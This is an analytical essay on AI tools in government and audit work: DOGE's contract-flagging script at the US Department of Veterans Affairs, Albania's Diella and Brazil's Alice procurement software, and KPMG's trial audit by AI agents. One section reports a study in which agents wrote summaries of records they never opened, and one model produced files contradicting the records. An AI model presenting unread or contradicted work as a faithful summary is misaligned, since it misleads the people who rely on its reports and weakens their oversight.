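In 2025, an AI tool marked more than 2,000 contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) as dispensable. The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in January 2025 and Elon Musk ran at the time. VA staff had much less information for spotting the tool's mistakes than the Stockholm baristas had for spotting a bad order in their own kitchen. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all considered the script flawed.

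### From a contract to a flag

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March 2025. *DOGE Days*, a post on his website, describes the existing contract review as a slow process in which staff found the PDF, contacted whoever was responsible and worked out whether the VA needed the service. The department had about 90,000 contracts, and an executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review theirs. Lavingia finished a first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He then spent a week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. ProPublica did not report how many he got through.

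The tool was a script with fixed steps, not an agent. It sent each contract to an OpenAI language model twice. The first time, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second time, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel, and gave a reason.

Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. That is probably about 1,700 words, since English text averages about six characters a word including spaces, though ProPublica put it at 2,500. The experts were puzzled, because OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

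The opening instructions, partly reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, told the model to spare contracts for medical record systems and other health technology that directly supported patient care. Most of the other criteria were vaguer.

| What the prompt asked for | What the model was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare "direct patient care" | How hospitals depend on support services | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
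| Cancel work that VA staff could easily do | Whether the VA had staff to do it | It flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
| Distinguish "soft services" from other work | A clear definition | It flagged many audit and compliance contracts |
| Cancel diversity programmes | A definition, and the later pages where details might appear | It flagged very few |

In one case the model marked every field it was supposed to extract as "not found". It still flagged the contract, because it treated the work as administrative and had no evidence of a link to patient care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. A simple rule could have sent any contract with empty fields to a person, with no recommendation from the model. The VA's payment program of the 1970s also lacked this kind of check.

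DOGE staff revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a session where a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If people correct only the missed cancellations, the tool will flag more and more contracts that the department needs.

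### A thousand contracts at $34 million each

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the repeated figure. At $34 million each, these contracts would total $37.4 billion. The VA valued all of its roughly 90,000 contracts at more than $67 billion, in a press release reprinted as WeSalute's *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*. About one contract in 80 would therefore have accounted for more than half of the money.

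Some of the wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts, and others from unrelated numbers on the page. The correct figures were in public databases. Lavingia accepted that his method caused errors but said VA staff later corrected them.

The department's own figures make that hard to trust. In May 2025 it told Congress that it had terminated 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion, nearly twice what it had said all its contracts were worth. The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later found large errors in the list, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). Sixteen contracts were listed at $1 billion or more, but none was worth more than $150 million. One listed at over $21 billion was worth about $74 million.

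VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not know contracting terms. Nobody has shown that the AI tool's figures ended up in the list. But the department did not catch a $21 billion error before sending it to Congress, so it might also miss an error of $34 million.

### How many contracts the VA cancelled

By June 2025, ProPublica had found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because the VA had started cutting contracts before Lavingia arrived. In late February, Secretary Doug Collins announced hundreds of cancellations, and someone leaked a list of more than 870. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*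 reported that on 3 March the VA reduced the number to 585, worth $1.8 billion, about half of which it had already spent.

The inspector general published a fuller count in September 2026. Of 2,210 contract actions examined, the VA had terminated 435 for good, reinstated 100 after terminating them, and never terminated the other 1,675. These totals cover the whole campaign and do not separate the tool's suggestions from other requests.

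Even if all 535 terminations had been on the tool's list, nearly three quarters of the 2,000 or more flagged contracts would have remained in place, so the VA clearly did not automatically terminate every contract on the list. But the 1,675 contracts it never terminated are weak evidence of careful review. Over 1,100 of them were for supplies and health care, such as surgical implants and nursing homes, and the VA had included these in a July 2025 list for Congress of contracts it had terminated or was terminating. Some may have been listed through clerical errors, in which case no reviewer had to reject their termination.

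Accounts of what the VA cut also differ. The inspector general found that 86 per cent of the 435 terminated contracts were for consulting. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote in a June 2025 letter that most of more than 650 terminations appeared to affect direct services for veterans or critical operations (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). Their staff counted every contract in federal databases that the VA had ended "for convenience" between January and May. That count probably included routine terminations unrelated to DOGE, so the inspector general's figures are the better guide to this campaign.

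### What the human reviewers could check

Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department terminated none "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. The VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The department had earlier said career experts could stop a cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans. Blumenthal argued at a forum that the department had fed contracts into the tool without enough oversight, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025).

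The inspector general partly supported the department, finding that it had procedures for reviewing contracts before ending them and that its contracting officials generally followed federal rules. Heckman (2026) reported the same conclusion and the strict deadlines in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*.

On 21 February 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, get approvals and report back. One person would have had about 38 seconds for each, and a team of 20 about 12 minutes. Some offices did not finish, but four days later senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to go ahead with the terminations. Around that time, an internal email limited the case for keeping a contract to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or about 40 words.

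All of this happened before Lavingia wrote his tool, so it is not direct evidence of how staff treated his list. ProPublica did not report how long staff had to review the list. The February reviews do show what the VA counted as a review a few weeks earlier. In its March announcement, the VA described the process as "deliberative" and "multi-level".

Reviewers changed many of the decisions when they had more time. The number of proposed terminations fell as the February reviews continued. In a letter on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee website, lawmakers quoted Collins as saying that the VA had "rapidly reversed" some cuts after hearing from specialists in fields such as radiation safety and suicide prevention. Of the 535 contract actions that the VA terminated, it later reinstated 100. One was for auditing the invoices of firms that do disability exams. The VA went without those audits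 for about six months, and could have overpaid the firms by more than it saved by cancelling the contract.

It is unclear whether staff who checked the tool's list saw the model's reasons. Lavingia proposed a dashboard where contracting officers could look at flagged contracts, but neither he nor the VA has described what reviewers received. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not tell who made the final decisions, so an expert who disagreed with a cancellation might not have known whom to persuade.

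The model's reasons would not have helped a reviewer much by themselves. For the office internet contracts, the reasons were that the service was several layers removed from patient care and that the VA could probably provide it in-house. The first is true of most things a hospital buys. To test the second, a reviewer would need to know how many network engineers the VA had and whether it could hire more. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time and hoped to cut around 80,000 jobs, so a contract manager would probably not know which engineers would still be there in a year.

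Lavingia published the code in late March, with Musk's permission. Some contractors wrote to him after reading it, and an employee who found it could have learned that the model received only the opening pages. Few organisations are this open about how their software makes recommendations. But a reviewer with only a few hours to check a long list is unlikely to look for the source code.

In February the VA ended contracts whose reviews were incomplete, whereas an ordinary purchase stays unapproved, and the money unspent, when a reviewer runs out of time. The tool had a similar bias, since it flagged the ceiling lifts for lack of evidence that they mattered. When the software and the review both treat missing information as a reason to cancel, the reviewer cannot be relied on to catch the software's mistakes. It would have been safer to keep every contract until a named person had read it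 and agreed to end it.

Lavingia argued that nobody could review 90,000 contracts in 30 days by hand. At an hour per contract, about 560 people working full-time could do it in a month. That would have been disruptive but possible for a department with more than 470,000 employees, many of whom already managed these contracts. Checking only the 2,000 that the tool flagged would have taken 50 people about a week. An hour is too short to review a complicated contract, but it is enough to find out what the contract buys, such as ceiling lifts.

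### Who answered for the cuts

VA staff told Congress that a cancellation was not final until a contracting officer signed the termination letter and negotiated any settlement. Like the certifying officers of the 1970s, these officers signed off on decisions largely made elsewhere. The inspector general found that several people and offices had sent them instructions, with inconsistent lists that were hard to track.

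Lavingia wrote that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads made the real decisions. DOGE dismissed him in May 2025 after he gave a magazine interview, not because of errors in the tool. Blumenthal and King had asked the inspector general to examine the use of AI, but the findings Military Times reported concern deadlines, lists and totals. The inspector general made no recommendations.

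The VA responded that it had saved more than $1 billion without harming veterans. The inspector general had put the total value of the 435 terminated contract actions at $1.1 billion, including money the VA had already paid, but had not calculated any savings. Settlements had cost about $10.6 million by then.

DOGE's savings claims elsewhere had similar problems. It reported saving $1.76 billion by ending a military health technology contract, but GAO found that nobody had ended or reduced the contract, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026). GAO could not work out how DOGE had calculated the figure because DOGE did not answer its requests for meetings or documents.

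### Agents that summarised records without opening them

Lavingia's code kept the model from seeing most of each contract. An AI agent can open whichever files it needs, but it may not do so. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of invented public-service records and logged which files they opened. The four scenarios covered a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The records contained unfinished reviews, gaps and inconsistencies, and the researchers knew how each should be resolved.

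The researchers ran ten language models with each of four instructions 15 times per scenario, for 2,400 runs in total. Three instructions, such as "Do what you want," left the agent free to choose. The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the folder. They later added 600 runs with a vaguer request to look at the files and see what needed doing.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent opened the main records | Runs in which it produced something |
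|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 96.9 per cent | 18.7 per cent |
| See what needs doing (nine of the ten models) | 90 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Write a summary | 50.0 per cent | 86.0 per cent |

The agent produced something in 86 per cent of the 600 summary runs but opened the main records in only half, so in at least 36 per cent (216 runs) it produced something without opening them. A manager who received one of these summaries could not tell from the text whether the agent had read the records.

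The task may exaggerate the problem. Each folder had a README describing its contents, so an agent could write a passable short summary from the README and the file names alone. An agent might read more if it had to decide which hospital ward needed nurses. Many of the models were also small or old by 2026 standards, although the VA's tool used an outdated model too.

Agents without a clear task mostly read the files and did nothing else. When asked to see what needed doing, nine of the models mentioned at least one of the problems in 59 per cent of runs but worked on one in only 3.1 per cent. Some of this caution may have been sensible, since the agents could not ask questions. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction.

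Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers ran separately, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs with that request. In 35 per cent of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. It did more work than the other agents but also needed the most checking. Kozachek and Srivastava could find its errors because they had the correct answers, but a city official reading a fluent budget report would have to check it against the accounts.

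The researchers' university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603 because none of that model's files contradicted the records, though the model produced very little. Testing one model on one scenario costs about three dollars and takes about two hours. The VA could have run a similar test on 60 contracts that its experts had already judged, including a few whose opening pages didn't show what the contracts were for.

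## Public tenders: Albania's AI minister and Brazil's audit software

The VA ran its tool on contracts it had already signed, but Albania and Brazil have turned to software earlier, while contracts are still out to tender. In a tender, an agency publishes a notice of what it wants to buy, companies submit bids, and officials choose a winner by the criteria in the notice. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software called Diella would judge the bids. Brazilian auditors have had a program called Alice since 2014, but it only warns them about tenders that look wrong. They have used it long enough to count its mistakes. There are no reports yet of Diella handling a tender.

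### A chatbot joins the cabinet

Diella began as a chatbot that answered questions about public services on e-Albania, the state's website. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, developed it with OpenAI technology hosted by Microsoft, according to Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025). Its avatar was a woman in traditional dress.

Rama named Diella minister for public procurement on 11 September 2025. According to the summary of the announcement in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), its main job was to assess every bid independently and make Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption". A week later, parliament approved the new government after watching a recorded speech by Diella's avatar. Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

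Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, so TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025) called the appointment symbolic. The president's decree appointed Rama prime minister and, in Article 3, gave him direct responsibility for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025). This seems to have avoided the constitutional problem by making a person responsible.

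This did not satisfy the opposition Democratic Party, which asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions. A year after the appointment, no specific person was legally responsible for them, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a news agency report published in Uruguay. The report mentioned no ruling by the court. Both accounts may be right, since a prime minister can be politically responsible for a policy without signing the contract for a new school, but a company that loses that contract needs to know who signed it.

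Diella's role in tenders was still unclear when the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into it in September 2026. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told its reporters that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications. Around then, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a page from the government's news service, the Media and Information Agency.

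In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new purchasing system. He described his plans in a speech printed in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also supervise how officials write technical specifications, set budget ceilings and evaluate bids. People would still make the decisions, with technology supporting every step.

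On the scale of delegation used for the 4,000-dollar pump, Albania has sensibly pulled back from software that acts alone to software that advises, and it did so before the software had handled a tender. Bidders would still be spared gathering the same papers for every tender, which is useful and carries little risk as long as the registers are correct.

Rama's own figures also suggest that ordinary reforms can improve procurement considerably. He said that direct negotiations with no published notice fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025. Diella can't have contributed much to that fall, because nobody had yet built the system it was supposed to run.

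### The agency behind the software

AKSHI developed Diella and runs it. Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime are investigating whether AKSHI officials took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group. The group won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, faces charges and is under house arrest. Prosecutors have accused two businessmen whose technology companies dealt with the agency. The authorities have frozen more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. They also suspended a deputy police chief in Tirana on suspicion of protecting the group.

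These are accusations, and El País reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. But the case shows a weakness in Rama's promise, because someone could still bribe the people who can change the software's settings.

Suppose two companies bid to build a school, and the software scores their bids on price and quality. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price, and the other gets proportionately fewer.

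| | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total if price counts for 70 per cent | Total if price counts for 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €1.0 million | 100 | 60 | **88.0** | 84.0 |
| Company B | €1.2 million | 83.3 | 95 | 86.8 | **88.0** |

An administrator who has seen the bids can choose the winner by changing one scoring weight. The software would still apply the same rule to every bid and calculate the scores correctly. To prevent this, the government would have to publish the weights before the bids come in and have an organisation other than AKSHI keep the log of any later changes.

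Scoring also matters less when there is only one bid. By Rama's figures, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. In some cases, the market may have only one supplier. In others, an official may have written the specification so that only a friend's company could meet it, and an impartial evaluator would then correctly give that company the contract. Catching this requires reading the notice before the bids arrive, as Alice does.

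### A list of 21 unfair clauses

Alice belongs to the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the internal auditor of Brazil's federal government. The name is short for the Portuguese words for an analyser of tenders, contracts and notices. In *Alice* (2022), the CGU auditors Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira trace the software to early 2014, when the CGU's office in Mato Grosso circulated a list of 21 ways in which tender notices commonly restricted competition. A common restriction is to demand a certificate that no law requires. Checking a notice against the list meant reading all of it, and the CGU had no routine for reading notices before the contract began. It usually audited a purchase during the contract or afterwards, when recovering money could require a court case.

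The notices were public, but the developers first had to get past the purchasing website's captchas, small puzzles that block automatic downloads. The company that ran the site would have charged for a way around them, so the developers used a service whose workers solved captchas by hand for about 50 US cents per thousand. One of the auditors paid the bill himself. The developers also worked on their own computers until they got permission to use the CGU's.

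They collected 140,888 tenders from the previous two years, worth about 100 billion reais (a real was worth roughly 20 US cents for much of the period described here). They wrote tests for 13 of the 21 restrictions, estimated how often each test was right, and set aside the least accurate ones. The program searched for key phrases and then examined the words around them, which reduced false alarms.

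Auditors began trying Alice in September 2014. Some objected that it would steer them towards certain tenders when others might be worse, and that they had no time for extra work on top of their compulsory audits. The CGU let each department decide whether to use it, and by 2018 hardly anyone did. Rocha and colleagues report that the CGU found little wrong with the technology, but that there was no procedure every department had to follow. In *ALICE*, a later account by CGU staff, Borges, Belga and colleagues date the interruption to 2016 and also blame technical limits.

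The CGU then redesigned the work around the alerts. For tenders that meet set criteria for size and risk, Alice now opens a task in the audit system, and an auditor must confirm or dismiss the warning. The work takes eight days from publication, compared with an average of about 400 days for a conventional CGU audit. This often lets the agency correct the notice before bidding starts.

By the mid-2020s Alice had 37 tests and ran them on about 500 tenders a day. Some still search the text for restrictive clauses. Others look up companies in government databases, for example to see whether a bidder is on the list of firms barred from public contracts. Another test checks for overpricing by comparing an item's price with what the government has paid before, allowing for quantity and place.

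### How many alerts auditors followed up

Rocha and colleagues give figures for 2021 that show how quickly the numbers shrink.

| Step in 2021 | Number | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that Alice read | 139,566 | |
| Purchases by bodies that the CGU audits | 35,461 | 25 per cent |
| Alerts on those purchases | 4,528 | 13 per cent |
| Alerts with an analysis on record | 646 | 14 per cent |

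Auditors therefore recorded a review of about one alert in seven. They may have settled others by phone, and the agencies' own control staff also receive the alerts. Under exception review, a flagged payment usually waits until someone looks at it. A flagged tender, however, goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so an auditor who ignores an alert faces no immediate consequence.

The CGU has since concentrated on the largest purchases. In 2024 Alice scanned 19,904 purchases within the CGU's remit, and auditors carried out 206 preventive audits, according to CGU figures in Jornal Panorama Minas, a regional newspaper. Auditors therefore examined about one purchase in a hundred, but those 206 were worth 25.57 billion reais, or 124 million each on average. The audits saved 257 million reais, about 1 per cent of the value examined. Auditing the largest tenders first is reasonable with so few auditors,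 but overcharging on small local contracts, such as those for school meals, will probably go unaudited.

The value of suspended tenders is much larger than the savings. From 2019 to June 2022 the CGU recorded 9.7 billion reais in tenders that showed signs of fraud or error and that agencies suspended or cancelled. This total counts the full value of each tender. If an agency suspends a tender for 100 million reais, corrects the quantities and relaunches it at 90 million, it saves 10 million but adds 100 million to the total.

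The totals also vary with the source. For 2020, Rocha and colleagues report 500 million reais in suspended or cancelled tenders, while the CGU's annual report for that year gives 718 million. The CGU, which both runs Alice and counts its results, credits the tool with contributing to 70 "financial benefits" worth 2.98 billion reais in 2025 (*Relatório de Gestão*, 2026). That is more than eleven times the saving for 2024, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

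Agencies' responses to auditors are better evidence of Alice's value. In 2019 the CGU intervened in 41 tenders, of which agencies revoked nine, suspended 15 and adjusted 11. Agencies would probably not have acted on 35 of the 41 interventions if the auditors' objections had been groundless.

In 2016, the CGU gave Alice to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the external auditor, which has since developed it separately. TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação* reports that the court used Alice on technology purchases between April 2022 and February 2023, examining 95 notices worth more than 6 billion reais and sending 42 messages. A national version covers notices from states and cities. The competition authority, Cade, has a program called Cérebro that searches bids for signs of collusion, such as companies taking turns to win or supposed rivals submitting similarly worded proposals. A 2018 operation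 based on Cérebro found evidence of collusion by 13 companies in 50 tenders.

### False alarms and missed cases

Most of Alice's alerts seem to be wrong. In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, Dantas and Martins checked all 17 alerts that CGU auditors had handled in 2021 for three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies. Thirteen of the 17 (76 per cent) were unfounded. Alice had flagged lift maintenance in São Paulo, LED lamps in Rio de Janeiro and meal vouchers for employees.

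That rate may not hold for other agencies. Dantas and Martins, who are CGU auditors, chose the three companies partly because the data was easy to get, and 17 alerts is a small sample. State-owned companies also follow a different procurement law from ministries, and the tests did not account for the difference.

Even so, the false alarms cost little. One auditor spends up to seven working days on an alert, so the 17 took at most 119 days, or roughly 140,000 reais at the auditors' pay of about 25,000 reais a month. Changes to three of the tenders saved 18.4 million reais. About 90 per cent of that came from a single tender, for a modular data centre. Without it, the saving would have been 1.9 million reais, still more than ten times the cost of the auditors' time.

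Brazil's defence ministry had a worse rate. Its internal control office received 127 reports from Alice in 2025, and 29 of them contained alerts. Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026) classes one of the 29 as well founded. That alert came in December, after all 24 alerts from January to November had been unfounded, so the staff had good reason to expect another false alarm.

The ministry concluded that Alice had been effective, which is generous given that it produced only one good alert in a year. Some of the 28 alerts may have had more substance than the ministry found, because its staff were judging its own purchases. The CGU could test this cheaply by having outside auditors review the same 28 without seeing the ministry's answers.

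The bigger gap is that neither evaluation measured how many bad tenders Alice misses. In 2021 at least 30,933 purchases within the CGU's remit produced no alert. Nobody knows what percentage of those notices contained an unfair clause, but if it was 2 per cent, Alice missed about 620, nearly as many as the alerts that auditors reviewed. A test that searches for certain wording will miss the same restriction in other words, and testing a notice cannot show whether the agency needs the goods.

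Checking whether Alice misses serious faults would not take long. The defence ministry had 98 reports without alerts in 2025. If one in ten of those purchases had a serious fault, staff who read 30 of the reports at random would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The CGU regularly reviews its tests and switches off those that perform poorly, but a review that looks only at alerts will tend to reduce their number and cannot show which tests are missing.

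### What a losing bidder can challenge

A company that lost a tender for hospital beds and suspected that the specification was written to fit a rival's product would be in a quite different position in Albania than in Brazil.

| | Diella, as planned in late 2026 | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Supervises specifications and the evaluation of bids | Warns auditors and the purchasing agency |
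| Who decides | People, though the government has not said which | The agency running the tender |
| What outsiders can see | Every page of the process, by Rama's promise | Not the tests, which the CGU keeps secret |
| Who is responsible | The prime minister, by the decree; no named official for each award | The managers of the unit running the tender |

In Brazil, the company would have to direct its complaint at the agency, because an alert neither awards a contract nor excludes a bidder. According to the defence ministry's report, staff who review an alert do not approve the tender, and the unit running it remains responsible. So a manager cannot defend a rigged specification by pointing out that Alice did not flag it.

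This division also makes it easier to justify keeping the tests secret. Dantas and Martins left the individual tests out of their article because publishing them could help people evade them. The secrecy does bidders little harm, because the agency must still defend its decision on grounds that do not depend on Alice. If software scored the bids, secret criteria would be much harder to defend, because a company cannot contest a score without knowing how the software reached it.

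But secrecy may be getting harder to maintain. The CGU has connected Alice to the federal purchasing system, so buyers can see warnings while they are still planning a purchase. Honest buyers will fix mistakes at this stage, when it is easiest, but dishonest ones can reword an unfair clause until the warning disappears. The CGU could reduce this risk by keeping some tests for auditors only and recording every draft that triggers an alert.

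Albania has promised bidders more openness than it first planned. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. He said that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, contrary to the original idea, and that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen".

Being able to inspect the file is a real improvement, but to appeal, the hospital-bed company would also need someone with the power to reverse the award, enough time to complain before the agency signs the contract, and an explanation specific to its bid. A page showing that Diella gave it 71 points for quality is of little use if nobody can explain why it did not get 80.

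In *AI in public Procurement*, a policy paper on Albania, Brojka (2026) argues that governments must provide a legal framework for using AI responsibly. The most urgent part of that framework concerns the official who signs the award. If Diella has evaluated twelve bids and the official sees only the ranking, she is in much the same position as the certifying officers of 1977, who vouched for payments based on a computer's totals. Albania can still avoid this because the system is not yet built. Each tender notice could name the official who will sign, and the rules could require her to score a few of the bids herself before she sees Diella's ranking.

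## KPMG's parallel audit by AI agents

In 2026 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had more than 100 AI agents examine the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while its ordinary team audited the same accounts. The trial gave the agents much of the work that people do when they audit a large company. Junior accountants normally trace the invoices, and managers review their work. The partner who signs the audit opinion relies on both and personally checks very little of the accounts.

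KPMG disclosed the experiment, Project Exponential, in November 2026 without naming the company being audited. The agents' audit ran in parallel, and KPMG did not rely on its results when signing off the accounts. The fullest account is a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished, and most of its findings come from Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit. Auditors already used AI for particular tasks, but no one had used it across all phases of a large UK audit.

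### From planning to the opinion

An audit begins with planning, when the auditors learn how the company makes its money and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. They then test the company's controls and figures. Finally, they check that the accounts disclose everything the rules require, weigh the errors they have found and form an opinion.

KPMG described the agents' work in Project Exponential only in general terms. The agents gathered data, analysed and documented it, and drafted conclusions. Agents on different parts of the audit worked with each other and could suggest next steps. KPMG has been more specific about the agents in Clara, the software its auditors use every day. The last column of the table draws on KPMG (2025) and KPMG (2026), two announcements by its American firm.

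| Phase | What the auditors of a water company might do | What KPMG says the agents in Clara do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide that staff may have recorded repairs as new equipment | Suggest risks and draft the first documents |
| Testing controls | Check that the right supervisor approved fifty pump orders | Carry out parts of the tests |
| Testing the figures | Trace expenses to invoices and look for bills the company has not recorded | Do both, and analyse every transaction in some areas |
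| Completion | Check the notes to the accounts against the rules and reach an opinion | Help to complete the checklist of required disclosures |

It might help to have agents work together, for example when searching for unrecorded bills. Suppose a £3,000 pump arrives on 28 December, three days before the company's financial year ends, and a clerk records the invoice in January. The company's recorded year-end debts are then £3,000 too low. An agent that reads January's payments could notice the delivery date and alert the agent that checks equipment, because the pump is probably missing from the list of assets as well.

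### What the staff did

KPMG's staff built the agents in four months. They set each agent's objectives and supplied information about the company's business and its previous audits. Staff checked the agents periodically during the work and challenged their conclusions before finalising the audit opinion. The team included two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff, but KPMG declined to give its exact size.

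The agents prepared work for people to approve, but KPMG hasn't said how much of it those people read. The system does record the agents' interactions with documents, down to individual characters, and the time of each interaction. A reviewer could use this log to catch an agent that had summarised a contract without opening it, as agents often did with public records in Kozachek and Srivastava's tests.

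An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit. This tested whether a partner could follow the agents' work well enough to reach an opinion, which any firm would need to know before selling such audits. But the partner risked little by signing, since no investor would rely on the result. In a real UK audit, the firm and the partner in charge are fully responsible for quality whatever tools they use, as the accountancy body ACCA explains in *AI related risks in audit*. A partner with that responsibility might have asked for more evidence.

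### "Better questions" and a failed match

According to Burnet, the agents' audit agreed with the normal one in most cases. She said the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and asked "better questions" in some. She also said they processed large data sets much faster than people (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*).

This is plausible, because an accountant with time to read only fifty invoices can ask only about those, while software that reads all of them can raise questions about wider patterns, such as why one supplier's prices rise every December. But KPMG has not given an example of a better question or said whether any of the answers changed a figure in the accounts. If the agents did find a material error that the human team had missed, KPMG could hardly have ignored it just because the trial was experimental.

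In one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in. KPMG did not say which regulations or how the failure was discovered. If the agent reported that it could not match them, the arrangement worked as it should. If it wrongly reported that the company had complied and a reviewer happened to notice, reviewers may have missed other mistakes.

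Burnet said the project reinforced her view that auditors' technical knowledge and understanding of the business were essential. She told Ingham that she did not think AI would ever run an audit. She has a commercial reason to say so, because KPMG sells its partners' judgement, but her view also fits the trial, in which people set the agents' objectives and challenged their output.

### Testing every transaction

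Auditors have usually tested samples. Burnet compared this to dipping a fishing net into a river, and said that AI lets auditors stretch a net across it. Testing every entry removes the risk that a random sample misses a rare error. However, it would still miss the unrecorded pump, because December's accounts contain no entry for it.

Testing everything also produces more cases to explain. EY reports that its audit software processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of bookkeeping entries a year across 160,000 audits, an average of nearly 9 million per audit. If software flagged one line in a thousand, the auditors would have about 8,750 to investigate. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about nine months. The firm would have to raise the threshold or let agents dismiss most of the flags, and the auditors would again see only what the software selected.

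One company's experience has been better than this arithmetic suggests. In CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, Melissa Burgum, corporate controller of the consulting firm Accenture, says her auditors examine all of its revenue transactions and use algorithms to pick out the unusual ones. She reports slightly more findings but smaller samples. Accenture probably has tidier records than most companies. Will Bible, who leads digital products for Deloitte's auditors, said at the same meeting that full sets of good, reliable external evidence are hard to find. Without bank statements or customer confirmations to compare the entries with, auditors may learn only that the company's software records transactions consistently.

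### What a parallel audit can measure

A parallel audit lets a firm test software on a real company's records without exposing investors to the software's mistakes. The firm can also compare the results with a human audit of the same accounts to estimate how many errors both the software and the human auditors missed.

Suppose the human team finds 20 errors and the agents find 18, including 15 of the same ones. The agents found 75 per cent of the errors the humans found. If they also found 75 per cent of all the errors in the accounts, there were 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 in total. The two teams found 23 between them, so together they missed about one. If only nine errors had been the same, the estimated total would be 40, and the teams would have missed 11.

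This calculation assumes that errors the accountants miss are no harder for the agents to find than other errors. This is optimistic because a well-forged invoice may fool both. In Project Exponential, the agents also received information from previous audits, so they may have looked in the same places as the human team. Both problems make the estimate of missed errors too low.

KPMG could make this estimate from its own files, but it has not published how many errors either team found, or how many of the agents' findings were false alarms. Without those figures, "in most cases" could mean 55 per cent agreement or 99 per cent. Staff also challenged the agents' work, so to learn what the agents can do alone, KPMG would have to compare their first drafts, rather than the corrected versions, with the human audit.

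Agreement about a single company is also weak evidence, because most companies' accounts are probably sound. If one set of accounts in 20 contained a material error, a program that approved everything would be right 95 per cent of the time. KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits. At the same error rate, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 would contain a material error, in which case KPMG would learn nothing about whether the agents can catch one.

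KPMG could deal with this by adding old audits of companies that later had to correct their accounts. The language models' training data may cover the best-known scandals, so the firm would need to use obscure cases or change the names and figures. The agents would pass only if they found the error using the documents the original auditors had.

An outsider should judge the results, because KPMG built and ran the agents, approved their audit, announced how well they had done, and hopes to sell AI-based audits. KPMG gave a high-level overview to the Financial Reporting Council, the UK regulator, which published guidance on auditors' use of AI the same week. A retired partner from another firm could assess the results more thoroughly with both sets of working papers, especially if she didn't know which team had written which.

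KPMG has not published the cost either. It sees "clear time-saving opportunities" but would not say whether the savings would reduce its fees. KPMG International, which coordinates the firm's national businesses, has negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper.

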